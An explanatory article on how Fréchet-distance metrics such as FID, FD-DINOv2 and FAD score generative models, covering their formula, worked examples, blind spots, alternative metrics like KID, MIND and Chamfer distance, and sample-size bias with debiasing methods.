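# What Fréchet distances such as FID, DINOv2-based FID and FAD measure, and where they disagree with human judgement

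## How a Fréchet score is computed

The Fréchet distance (FD) measures how closely the output of a generative model, a program that produces new images, sounds or videos after training on real ones, resembles real data. To compute it, an evaluator passes a set of real samples and a set of generated samples through the same pretrained neural network, summarises each set of outputs by its mean and covariance, and calculates the distance between the two summaries. A lower score means the summaries are closer. The best-known version is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses an image classifier called Inception-v3 as the network. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) describes FID as arguably the most widely used metric for image generators. Other versions use the same arithmetic with a different network. FD-DINOv2 uses DINOv2, an image network trained without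 labels, and the Fréchet audio distance (FAD) uses an audio network. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) also lists versions for video and protein structures.

### The generators

Most image generators that researchers have scored this way are generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models. A GAN pairs two networks, as *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) explains. The generator turns a vector of random noise into an image, the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool the discriminator. A diffusion model also starts from noise but removes it gradually. In training, it receives real images with noise mixed in and learns to predict that noise or an equivalent quantity. This objective concerns single samples, and *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points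 out that it does not explicitly reduce the gap between the distributions of generated and real images, which is what a Fréchet distance is meant to measure.

A single trained diffusion model can have many FIDs, because its FID depends on settings that can be changed without retraining. One is the number of sampling steps, the rounds in which the model removes noise. More steps reduce the numerical error in each image. Another is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the model pushes each image towards its text prompt or class label. A higher scale usually reduces variety.

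A good generator needs both fidelity, meaning its individual samples look realistic, and diversity, meaning its samples cover the variety of the real data. A model that keeps producing the same flawless photograph of a dog has high fidelity but almost no diversity.

### From samples to two summaries

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, describe a two-step design that most such metrics share. An encoder turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, and a formula then compares the lists from real images with those from generated ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They passed every training image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. They ignored the predicted class and kept the output of the last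 pooling layer. This list of 2,048 numbers is the image's feature vector, and it represents the image as a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. They did the same with 50,000 generated images. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, still called comparing 50,000 generated images with training-set statistics standard practice.

Each set is now a cloud of points. Its mean, μ, is the average of all the feature vectors, another list of 2,048 numbers, and gives the centre of the cloud. Its covariance, Σ, is a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. The diagonal entries are the variances of the features, and each other entry measures how much two features vary together. Because the table is symmetric, it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. (The DINOv2 network that Yang and colleagues used gives 1,024 features per image, so its table has about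 half a million.) The rest of the calculation uses only the means and covariances, not the images, so an evaluator can compute those of the real data once, store them in a file, and reuse them for every generator.

### The formula

With r for the real set and g for the generated set, the distance is

FD = |μr − μg|² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(Σr^½ Σg Σr^½)^½)

The term |μr − μg|² is the squared distance between the two centres, calculated by subtracting one mean from the other feature by feature, squaring the differences and adding them up. The remaining terms compare the size and shape of the clouds. Tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so Tr(Σr) is the total variance of the real features and Tr(Σg) is that of the generated ones. The power ½ denotes a matrix square root, the matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. The last term measures how well the spreads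 of the two clouds match, and the formula subtracts more when the match is better. If the two covariances are identical, the subtraction cancels the variances and only the squared distance between the centres remains.

Many papers, including Heusel and colleagues', write (ΣrΣg)^½ for the last term, which has the same trace as the symmetric form. Yang and colleagues computed the symmetric form because they needed the distance at every training step, and software finds the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix much faster than those of a non-symmetric one.

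With a single feature the whole thing reduces to school algebra. The covariance is then just a variance, σ², and the second part becomes σr² + σg² − 2σrσg, which is (σr − σg)². So in one dimension

FD = (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)²

Suppose the real feature follows N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the generated feature follows N(1, 4), with mean 1 and variance 4. The means contribute (0 − 1)² = 1. The standard deviations are 1 and 2, so they contribute (1 − 2)² = 1. The distance is the sum, 2.

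Lee and Kim note that FD is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians (bell curves, in any number of dimensions) fitted to the two sets of features. If one Gaussian is a heap of sand to be reshaped into the other, FD is the smallest possible average of the squared distances the grains move. In the example, the best plan moves a grain at x to 1 + 2x, a shift of 1 + x, and the average of (1 + x)² over N(0, 1) is again 2.

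With more than one feature, the score also depends on the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, which describe how features vary together. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.6 among the real images and −0.6 among the generated ones. This could happen if cows and grass tended to appear together in the real photographs and apart in the generated ones. Applying the formula to each feature separately would give 0, but applying it to both together gives 4 − 3.2 = 0.8.

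Despite its name, FD is a squared distance. Heusel and colleagues wrote the formula as d², and researchers have reported the value of d² as "the FID" ever since. PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.frechet_distance* also returns the squared value, which it computes from two means and two covariances. A drop in FID from 20 to 10 therefore shortens the underlying distance by about 29%. Squaring also means that the FD between two distributions can exceed the sum of their FDs to a third. For example, three bell curves of equal width centred at 0, 1 and 2 have an FD of 1 between neighbours but 4 between the outer two.

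The distance is also symmetric, so swapping the real and generated sets leaves it unchanged. Vashist and colleagues object that one symmetric number gives the size of a discrepancy without showing whether it comes from poor fidelity or poor diversity. In one dimension, if the real data has standard deviation 1, generators with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 both score 0.25. The score doesn't distinguish the narrow generator, which has lost variety, from the wide one, which produces values that are rare or absent in the real data.

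### Why scores from different encoders have no common scale

Multiplying every feature by a constant c multiplies the Fréchet distance by c², because the covariances and the squared difference between the means both scale by c². In the example above, multiplying the features by 10 turns the two curves into N(0, 100) and N(10, 400) and raises the distance from 2 to 200, with no change in the data. Gao and colleagues had to guard against this when they trained an encoder to make FD as large as possible, since the encoder could have raised the distance just by inflating its features.

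Encoders differ in the number of features they produce and in the typical size of those features, which depends on architecture and training. Raw distances from two encoders are therefore in different units. To measure how large this effect is, Yang and colleagues used several encoders to compare 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which generators do not train on, with the training set. They did the same for images from pMF-B, a one-step image generator.

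| Encoder | FD of real validation images | FD of pMF-B images |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | 1.68 | 3.31 |
| DINOv2 | 14.19 | 143.69 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 56.87 | 109.54 |
| MAE | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The same real photographs score more than a thousand times higher with ConvNeXt-v2 as the encoder than with MAE. An FID of 10 and an FD-DINOv2 of 110 therefore cannot be compared, even to decide which result is better.

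To avoid this, Yang and colleagues divide the FD of the generated images by the FD of the real validation images in the same encoder. The constant c² cancels, and real validation images score exactly 1. The ratio, FDr, gives the distance of the generated images from the training data as a multiple of the distance for real validation images. For pMF-B it is 1.98 in Inception features and 10.13 in DINOv2 features. Scale can't explain this difference, so it must come from what the two sets of features respond to.

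### Where the name and the metric come from

Maurice Fréchet published a paper in 1957 on defining a distance between two probability distributions, and Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces how that work led to FID. Fréchet developed a proposal by his friend Paul Lévy to consider every way in which two random quantities with the given distributions could occur together, and take the smallest overall difference that any of these pairings allows. For two bell curves, measuring the difference by its mean square gives the one-dimensional formula above. Dowson and Landau (1982), in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, gave the formula for any number of dimensions and added that its covariance part is the square of a natural metric on covariance matrices. In optimal transport theory, the same quantity is named after Wasserstein, and Wu considers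 either name defensible. FID is not derived from the "Fréchet distance" between curves used in computer science, which goes back to Fréchet's 1906 doctoral thesis.

Heusel and colleagues applied the Gaussian formula to image generation in 2017, aiming to improve on the Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. They kept only the mean and covariance for practical reasons. They justified the Gaussian as the maximum-entropy distribution for a given mean and covariance, which roughly means that it assumes the least beyond those two quantities.

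The Inception Score is computed from the probability p(y|x) that the Inception classifier assigns to each class y for each generated image x. If an image contains a recognisable object, nearly all the probability should fall on a few classes, while the average over all images, p(y), should be spread widely. The score is exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]), where E is the average over the images and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is 10 if the images fall evenly into ten classes and the classifier is certain of each, and 1 if they all fall into one class. Salimans and colleagues reported that the score correlated very well with human judgement.

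The main defect of the Inception Score, and Heusel and colleagues' central objection to it, is that it does not compare the statistics of generated samples with those of real ones. *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018) pointed out that the score counts variety only between classes, so it does not penalise a model that repeats one perfect picture per class. The paper also noted that the score suits only natural photographs and not, for instance, handwritten digits. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, listed five shortcomings and concluded that the score fails to give useful guidance when comparing models.

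To show that FID did better than the Inception Score, Heusel and colleagues damaged real photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They added noise, blurred the images, covered parts with black rectangles, swirled them, turned some pixels black or white, and replaced up to three quarters of the faces with ImageNet pictures. In all six tests FID rose steadily with the damage. They converted the Inception Score into a distance that should also have risen, but it fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell.

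This is decent evidence that FID is the better of the two, but it only weakly supports the claim that FID agrees with people. Faces are a hard test for a score built on ImageNet classes, none of which is for faces. More importantly, the experiment involved no human ratings, so the claim that FID was consistent with human judgement relied on the safe assumption that people find a more damaged photograph worse. Modern generators also don't typically make mistakes that look like blurred or swirled photographs.

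### How people judge the same samples

In a real-or-fake test, participants see an image and decide whether it is real or generated. The human error rate is the share of images they misclassify, so a higher rate means a more convincing generator. Salimans and colleagues ran an early version with paid online annotators, who were right 52.4% of the time on handwritten digits, where guessing would give 50%, and misclassified 21.3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Results changed drastically once annotators received feedback on their mistakes, because they learned what flaws to look for. Error rates from experiments with different instructions or training are therefore not directly comparable. The test also measures only fidelity, as Stein and colleagues say of their own much larger experiment. Someone looking at one image cannot know whether the generator produces the same image every time.

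In a pairwise preference test, people choose the better of two outputs. Yang and colleagues, for example, showed voters two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class, hid which model had made which, and asked for the grid with higher visual fidelity. Voters could also declare a tie, which counted as half a win for each side. Such a test can detect differences between two generators that both look fairly realistic, but it measures their quality only relative to each other. For audio, researchers more often use listening ratings, in which people grade a clip on a fixed scale, commonly from 1 to 5, for sound quality or for how well it fits a text description. The researchers then average the grades.

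Researchers usually compare any of these results with a Fréchet distance by computing a correlation across a group of generators. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures only whether the two orderings agree. Suppose four generators have FIDs of 2, 4, 8 and 50 and human error rates of 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%. Both measures rank the generators in the same order from best to worst, so the Spearman correlation is −1. The Pearson correlation is only about −0.84, because the generator at 50 lies far off any straight line through the others. A strongly negative correlation indicates agreement here because better generators have lower distances and higher human error rates.

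## What a mean and a covariance leave out

A Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances, so with any encoder it is unaffected by differences between real and generated samples that leave these unchanged. In the simplest case, there is one feature. Suppose it follows N(0, 1) in real images, but equals −1 in half of the generated images and +1 in the other half. The generated feature has mean 0 and variance 1, since every value lies exactly 1 from the mean. The Fréchet distance is therefore 0, the best possible score, although the generator produces only two feature values and none near 0, where the real data are densest.

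### Different distributions at distance zero

For any real features that vary at all, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, and so at a Fréchet distance of 0. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) gives a short proof. If the real features are not Gaussian, the Gaussian with their mean and covariance is such a distribution. If they are Gaussian, we can construct one by placing each point one standard deviation above or below the mean along every principal axis, choosing the direction independently and with equal probability for each axis.

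*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to match a distribution's mean and covariance Σ exactly with few points. The method places two points on each principal axis, at a distance of √Tr(Σ) on either side of the mean, and gives each pair a probability equal to that axis's share of the total variance. Inception features have 2,048 axes, so a distribution over just 4,096 feature vectors can have an FID of 0 against the whole of ImageNet.

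Vashist and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. The real set is the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the origin. The generated set has six points: the origin and the corners of a slightly larger pentagon (radius √5/2, about 1.12) turned by 36 degrees. Both sets have their mean at the origin and, with the usual sample divisor of n − 1, a covariance of 5/8 times the identity matrix. The FD between them is therefore 0, even though no generated point coincides with a real one.

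These are points in feature space, and it isn't obvious that any images have the required features. Chen therefore tried it with pixels, starting from 512 images of random noise and adjusting them until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise. Their FID was 24.7, while a second set of real photographs scored 58.6. (Both numbers are large partly because 512 images are very few for FID.)

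This comparison favours the noise, because Chen fitted it to the same photographs that served as the reference set, including accidents of that small sample that no fresh set of photographs could reproduce. In a fairer experiment, Chen drew fresh samples from CIFAR-10 features and from a two-humped distribution with the same mean and covariance. With 2,000 samples, the two-humped set scored 24.5 and the real features scored 24.3. Increasing the sample size to 25,000 lowered the scores to 2.00 and 1.99 but did not separate them.

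### Different faults with the same score

Adding the formula's terms into a single number also loses information. The narrow and wide generators from the earlier one-dimensional example, N(0, 0.25) and N(0, 2.25), both have an FD of 0.25 from N(0, 1). So does N(0.5, 1), which has the right spread but a mean that is half a standard deviation too high.

In this case the means and variances are enough to tell the models apart. An evaluator could identify the shifted model by reporting the mean term separately, and distinguish the narrow model from the wide one by comparing their variances.

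A real generator can also get nearly the same score with different faults. Chen generated 500 images of one ImageNet class with DiT-XL/2, a widely used diffusion model, at several guidance scales. The FID was 121.0 at a scale of 1 and 121.3 at a scale of 8. Chen also measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. Precision was 0.41 at a scale of 1 and 0.77 at a scale of 8, while recall fell from 0.73 to 0.11, which means the images were more realistic but much less varied at the higher scale.

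Chen's proposed remedy, ZID, combines six statistics based on similarities between samples. It reports how much the real and generated sets differ, a p-value from shuffling the real and generated labels, and, where the evidence is clear, whether the generated set is too narrow or too wide. For all six classes tested, it labelled the DiT-XL/2 images too wide at a guidance scale of 1 and too narrow at 2, 4 and 8.

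### KID and MIND

The best-known alternative to the Gaussian summary is the kernel Inception distance (KID), which Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, introduced. KID keeps the Inception features but compares samples in pairs. A function called a kernel, k(x, y), gives the similarity of two feature vectors, and the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = mean k(real, real′) + mean k(generated, generated′) − 2 × mean k(real, generated)

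If both sets come from the same distribution, pairs within a set are on average as similar as pairs across sets, so the terms cancel. The estimator does not compare any sample with itself. This makes it unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the true value at any sample size. It can also be slightly negative.

KID's kernel is (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features. With one feature this expands to x³y³ + 3x²y² + 3xy + 1, and the discrepancy becomes

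KID = (difference in mean cubes)² + 3(difference in mean squares)² + 3(difference in means)²

So KID goes one moment further than FD, to the mean cube, which reflects how lopsided a distribution is. A generated feature that equals 2 in a fifth of the images and −0.5 in the rest has mean 0 and variance 1, so its FD from N(0, 1) is 0. But its mean cube is 1.5, compared with 0 for N(0, 1), so its KID is 2.25. The ±1 example is symmetric, so its mean cube and KID are both 0. Chen points out that KID is 0 in any number of dimensions when all moments up to the third agree. KID also did no better than FID on the noise images, with an estimate of about −0.00005 for the noise and 0.00001 for real photographs.

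Some other kernels avoid this problem. Bińkowski and colleagues explain that with a "characteristic" kernel, such as the Gaussian exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. CMMD, a later metric, uses a Gaussian kernel with a different encoder. However, someone has to choose the Gaussian kernel's width σ. The kernel also decays exponentially with distance, which Bińkowski and colleagues found to be a serious problem in high dimensions.

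The Monge Inception distance (MIND) of Berthet and colleagues compares feature distributions without kernels. It projects every real and generated feature vector onto a random direction in feature space, which leaves two lists of single numbers. It then sorts both lists, pairs the numbers in order, and averages the squared differences. This gives the exact squared 2-Wasserstein distance along that direction, with no Gaussian assumption. MIND averages the result over up to 1,000 directions and multiplies it by three times the number of features, so that its values resemble FIDs. In the ±1 example, sorting pairs negative values with −1 and positive ones with +1, and the average squared difference is about 0.40 before the multiplication. With unlimited data, MIND is zero only for identical distributions. Berthet and colleagues recommend using 5,000 samples, whereas FID commonly uses 50,000.

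They also tested how easily someone could cheat FID. They took 4,096 copies of a single image and invisibly changed each one to push its features towards one of the 4,096 points in their construction. The FID of this set fell to 11.2% of its original value. Although the attack was aimed at FID, it also reduced a Gaussian-kernel MMD to 12.2% of its original value and MIND to 31.1%.

Chen's tests suggest that the newer metrics improve on FID, but unevenly. Chen distorted real CIFAR-10 features in eight ways, at increasing strength, and measured the Spearman correlation between each metric and the strength. In four of the eight, Chen restored the original mean and covariance after the distortion, which left no difference for FID to measure. In those four, FID's correlations were within 0.05 of zero and KID's never rose above 0.20. Averaged over all eight, the correlations were 0.27 for FID,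 0.38 for KID, 0.53 for MIND and 0.83 for Chen's own ZID. MIND's worst result was about zero, probably because the random directions it uses mix all the features together, and such mixtures tend towards a bell curve even when the individual features do not.

### Precision, recall and Chamfer distance

KID and MIND still combine different kinds of fault into one number, whereas precision and recall use two numbers to separate them. To compute precision, an evaluator draws a ball around each real feature vector, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real samples that fall inside at least one ball drawn in the same way around the generated feature vectors.

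The weakness of this method is that the balls can be so large that they cover places with no real data, as the pentagons show. Neighbouring corners of the real pentagon are 1.18 apart, so with k = 1 every real ball has a radius of 1.18. The origin is 1 away from each corner, and each of the outer generated points is 0.66 away from its two nearest corners. All six generated points are therefore inside a real ball, and precision is 1. Recall is also 1, for the same reason.

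Vashist and colleagues found the same problem with photographs. They added noise to compressed versions of 5,000 images and decoded them, which visibly damaged the pictures. Precision and recall, measured against the undamaged originals, stayed at 1.00 at every noise level. The scores also depend heavily on k, and raising it from 1 to 3 increased one generator's precision from 0.52 to 0.78. Exact copies cause the opposite failure. When Vashist and colleagues built a set from 10,000 real images repeated five times each, every image's nearest neighbour was a copy of itself, so the balls had zero radius and recall was exactly 0.

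*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) criticised precision and recall for overestimating the region that the data occupy, being sensitive to outliers and failing to detect some losses of variety. To fix these problems, it proposed density, which counts how many real balls contain each generated sample, and coverage, the share of real balls that contain at least one generated sample. On the pentagons, coverage is 1 and density is 2.5, although identical distributions should give a density of about 1.

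Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics, including these two, through simple artificial tests with known answers. Every metric failed many of the tests. None passed a test with a large difference in one dimension and no difference in many others, and density sometimes reached about 200. They advise against using any of the metrics to decide whether a model is good in absolute terms. Artificial data differ from photographs, but Räisä and colleagues argue that a metric that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. That seems right, although the tests don't show how often each failure occurs with real images.

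Vashist and colleagues propose Chamfer distance as an alternative that does not use balls. Chamfer fidelity is the average distance from each generated sample to the nearest real one, and Chamfer coverage is the average distance from each real sample to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. For the pentagons, fidelity is 0.72 and coverage is 0.66, so the scores distinguish the two sets. In the noise test, both scores rose steadily with the damage. Because each score is an average over individual images, an evaluator can also find the generated images furthest from any real one and the real images the generator has missed.

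Chamfer distance has its own bias, though, towards the middle of the data. If real features followed a standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions, a fresh real sample would be about 60 away from the nearest of 50,000 others, while the centre of the distribution would be only about 45 away from a typical sample. A generator that produced only the centre point would therefore score better than real data on both Chamfer scores. Image features are far from this idealised case, and Chamfer coverage did worsen, from 10.09 to 12.99, when Vashist and colleagues cut a set of real images from 1,000 ImageNet classes to 100. Still, the calculation is a reason to be cautious about using Chamfer distance to overrule another metric.

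Vashist and colleagues use it that way. They identify two models, Priming-L and IMM, that score better than DiT-XL/2 on FD-DINOv2 but worse on both Chamfer scores. Both models generate an image in one or a few steps.

| Model | FD-DINOv2 | Precision | Recall | Chamfer fidelity | Chamfer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priming-L, 1 step | 88.12 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 60.66 | 54.09 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 108.55 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
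| IMM, 4 steps | 163.24 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 67.01 | 55.63 |
| DiT-XL/2, 50 steps | 168.70 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 62.20 | 54.82 |

Vashist and colleagues conclude that a better encoder is not enough as long as the metric uses a Gaussian summary and reports a single score. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The cases had no human raters, so they show that the two metrics disagree but not which is right. Precision, which measures fidelity, ranks the models the same way as Chamfer distance. Recall, which measures diversity, is higher for the few-step models in both cases, and the first pair's gap in Chamfer coverage is only 0.18. The Chamfer scores in the table also use features rescaled to unit length, while FD-DINOv2 uses the original features, so the two metrics differ in more than the Gaussian summary.

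### How much the Gaussian summary matters in practice

The examples with an FD of 0 are all artificial. The evidence so far suggests that the errors ordinary generators make mostly do change the mean or the covariance.

Stein and colleagues computed three distances for 41 generators: FD, a version of FD that corrects for the number of samples, and the kernel distance, which applies KID's formula to any encoder's features. With the encoder fixed, the three were very highly correlated and ranked the generators in essentially the same order, and Stein and colleagues recommend keeping FD. They suggest two explanations for the agreement, which they did not test: the features may be close enough to Gaussian for the mean and covariance to suffice, and the error from using a limited number of samples may be similar for every generator and so leave the ranking unchanged.

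The kernel distance uses a cubic kernel, so it compares only the first three moments of the distributions, one more than FD. Its agreement with FD shows that third moments add little to the rankings, but it doesn't show that higher moments are unimportant.

Comparisons with more sensitive metrics partly fill this gap. Berthet and colleagues followed a diffusion model through training and found that MIND and FID were highly correlated, especially in the later stages. Chen varied the truncation of StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN that generates faces. Truncation keeps the random input close to its average, which makes the faces more typical and less varied. FID, KID, a Gaussian-kernel MMD and ZID all ranked the settings in the same order. In the DiT-XL/2 experiment, images generated at a guidance scale of 2 were closest to the real ones by FID, KID and ZID, each averaged over the six classes. The metrics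 agreed less within individual classes. In two of the six, a scale of 2 was best by FID, but 1 was best by KID and ZID.

One reason for the agreement is that common faults change the mean and covariance. If a generator never draws dogs, the features that respond to dogs have a lower mean and variance. Chen removed two of the ten classes from sets of 200 real CIFAR-10 images and counted how often each metric detected the loss. FID detected it in 93% of trials, KID in 88%, ZID in 85% and MIND in 83%. Vashist and colleagues kept all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a set of real images but increased the combined share of 100 of them from 10% to 90%. FID rose from 0.76 to 26.64. Recall, which should have fallen if it changed at all, rose from 0.711 to 0.740.

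The full covariance also seems worth the extra samples it needs. Stein and colleagues tried an approximate sliced Wasserstein distance that uses only the mean and total variance of each set. It needed fewer samples than FD, but it did not correlate well with human judgements and did not seem to respond to lost variety.

This evidence doesn't rule out large remaining faults in a generator trained to match the mean and covariance, because that training does nothing to limit them. For generators trained in other ways, the choice of encoder matters far more than the choice between FD and a kernel distance. In Vashist and colleagues' measurements, the image generator RAR-XL has a better FID than DiT-XL/2 at 250 steps (1.19 versus 1.92). With DINOv2 features, the same formula reverses the ranking, giving 263.36 for RAR-XL and 108.55 for DiT-XL/2.

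## Sample size and file processing

Evaluators estimate a generator's mean and covariance from a limited number of images, so both estimates contain chance errors. These errors raise the FID even of a generator whose images follow the same distribution as the real ones. Resizing and compressing the images can also change an FID, sometimes by more than the difference between competing models.

### Why a finite sample raises the score

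The Fréchet distance adds up squared differences, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. If a single feature follows N(0, 1) in both the real and the generated images, and the evaluator knows the real distribution exactly, the true distance is 0. With n generated images, the average squared error is 1/n for the sample mean and about 1/(2n) for the sample standard deviation. The one-dimensional formula adds the two, so the expected score is about 1.5/n.

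With d independent features of variance 1, the errors in the mean contribute d/n. For the covariance, write the estimate as I + H, where I is the true covariance (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and H contains the errors. The covariance part of the formula then becomes the sum of (√(1 + h) − 1)² over the eigenvalues h of H. When h is small, √(1 + h) is about 1 + h/2, so each term is about h²/4. The squared eigenvalues of H add up to the same total as its squared entries. If the features are Gaussian, each of the d diagonal entries has a variance of about 2/n, and each of the d(d − 1) others has a variance of about 1/n. The expected total is therefore d(d + 1)/n, and a quarter of it goes into the score:

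expected FD ≈ d/n + d(d + 1)/(4n)

With d = 1 this gives 1.5/n again. With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 21. Nearly all the bias comes from the covariance, which has far more entries to estimate than the mean.

Real Inception features produce a much smaller bias because their variances are unequal and mostly well below 1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, derive the terms for unequal variances (this is a different Chen from the author of *What FID Hides*). If the variances along the principal axes are λ₁ to λd, a perfect generator's expected score is about

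(1/n) × [1.5 × the sum of all λᵢ + the sum over all pairs of λᵢλⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ)]

A pair of axes that both have variance 1 adds 0.5 to the bracket, while a pair with variances of 1 and 0.01 adds only about 0.01. The constant in the brackets depends on these variances, and it also changes because real features are not exactly Gaussian, but in both cases the bias still declines as 1/n.

These approximations work best when n is much larger than d. Berthet and colleagues point out that with 2,048 or fewer images, the estimated covariance of Inception features is rank-deficient, meaning that the estimated variance is zero in some directions.

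### A check with real photographs

Vashist and colleagues computed the FID between random subsets of ImageNet's training images and the full training set of 1.2 million. The subsets come from the same distribution as the full set, so the true distance is 0. The FID was 4.13 with 10,000 images, 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000. These scores closely match a bias proportional to 1/n, where n is the subset size, which would reduce 4.13 to 1.38 with 30,000 images and 0.83 with 50,000.

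Chen's scores between two sets of real CIFAR-10 features fit the same pattern: they fell by a factor of 12.2 when the number of samples rose by a factor of 12.5. Both sets were small, which roughly doubles the bias compared with having only one small set.

Vashist and colleagues interpret their scores differently. They conclude that a low FID shows only that the mean and covariance match, not that a model has learned the full distribution. Their conclusion is correct, but this experiment isn't good evidence for it, because a random subset of real photographs is a fair sample of the full distribution and should score well.

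They also worry that a model could get a low FID by memorising images. Suppose a generator memorised the 10,000 photographs and returned each one five times. The repeats would leave the mean and covariance essentially unchanged, so its FID at 50,000 images would still be 4.13, compared with 0.85 for 50,000 different photographs. The higher FID would reflect the missing variety, but many readers would still consider 4.13 a good score.

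Sampling bias of this size would also account for about half of the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues measured for 50,000 real validation photographs.

### Whether the bias changes rankings

The bias differs between generators, so it can affect their ranking even at a fixed sample size. Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed this in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*. They write the bias as K/N, where N is the number of generated images and K depends on the generator. When they plotted FID against 1/N for several GANs, the points lay close to straight lines with very different slopes. Those GANs produced different kinds of images, but Chong and Forsyth also trained two GANs with the same architecture separately on the same faces, and which one had the better FID depended on the sample size.

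The example with unit variances shows how a worse generator can win. If every generated feature has a standard deviation of s instead of 1, the expected score is about

d(1 − s)² + s²d/n + s × d(d + 1)/(4n)

The first term is the true distance and the other two are bias, which shrinks as s decreases. With 2,048 features and 10,000 images, this formula gives a perfect generator a score of 105.1. A generator with s = 0.97 has a true distance of 1.8 but scores 103.8. The bias can therefore favour a generator that has lost some variety. Such reversals can occur even with 50,000 samples. Chen and colleagues cite a 2,048-dimensional example from Bińkowski and colleagues in which FID consistently gives the wrong order at that sample size.

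Chong and Forsyth's conclusion that researchers should never compare generators by their FID at a fixed sample size seems too strict for current ImageNet generators. Chen and colleagues estimated the error of the ordinary FID for seven GAN, diffusion and autoregressive models (autoregressive models build an image piece by piece). At 50,000 images the error averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation across the models of 0.03. At 10,000 images the figures were 3.59 and 0.13. The bias is large but nearly the same for all seven models, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.5 between two of them at the same sample size. This also supports Stein and colleagues' suggestion that the error is similar enough across generators to leave rankings unchanged.

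Differences in FID below about 0.1 are less trustworthy, partly because FID varies from one random sample to the next. Chong and Forsyth evaluated each of five GANs 50 times with 50,000 images and found standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.06. With smaller samples, FID can fail to distinguish real images from generated ones. In Berthet and colleagues' test on 64-pixel ImageNet images, FID needed more than 10,000 images to do this, while MIND needed 5,000.

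### Extrapolating to an infinite sample

Bińkowski and colleagues showed that no estimator of FID can be unbiased for every distribution. But because the bias falls as 1/n, an evaluator can estimate and subtract most of it. Chong and Forsyth's method, FID∞, starts with the features of 50,000 generated images. It computes FID at 15 sample sizes, evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000, and shuffles the features before each calculation. It then fits a straight line to the scores as a function of 1/n and takes the line's value at 1/n = 0, which corresponds to an infinite sample.

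Scores at two sample sizes are enough to estimate the true distance if each score equals that distance plus K/n, where n is the number of images and K is a constant. Subtracting 0.5 times the score at 10,000 images from 1.5 times the score at 30,000 cancels the K/n terms. For Vashist and colleagues' real photographs, this gives 1.5 × 1.37 − 0.5 × 4.13 = −0.01, very close to the true distance of 0.

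To test the method, Chong and Forsyth used 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, and the predictions closely matched the measured scores. They also replaced the generators' random noise inputs with Sobol sequences, which cover the input range more evenly than random draws. This made repeated scores slightly more consistent. Audio researchers use the same kind of extrapolation for FAD.

Chen and colleagues (October 2026) prove that, ignoring constant factors, the ordinary FID has an error of up to √(d/n) + d²/n, where d is the number of feature dimensions and n is the number of images. The first term is random variation and the second is bias. FID∞ reduces the bias to d³/n², so the number of images needed for a given accuracy grows as d^1.5 instead of d². Their new method, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), has an error of at most √(d/n), and they prove that no method can improve on that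 by more than a constant factor.

RTD first makes a rough estimate of the covariance from part of the sample. It then expands the matrix square root in the Fréchet formula as a series of corrections to that estimate, which involve products of the remaining errors. Squaring a single noisy estimate gives a result that is too high on average, so RTD uses a separate batch of images for each factor in a product, which makes the factors' errors independent and avoids this bias.

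The same paper improves extrapolation with a method called VALE, which can fit a curve instead of a straight line and gives less weight to the noisier scores from small samples.

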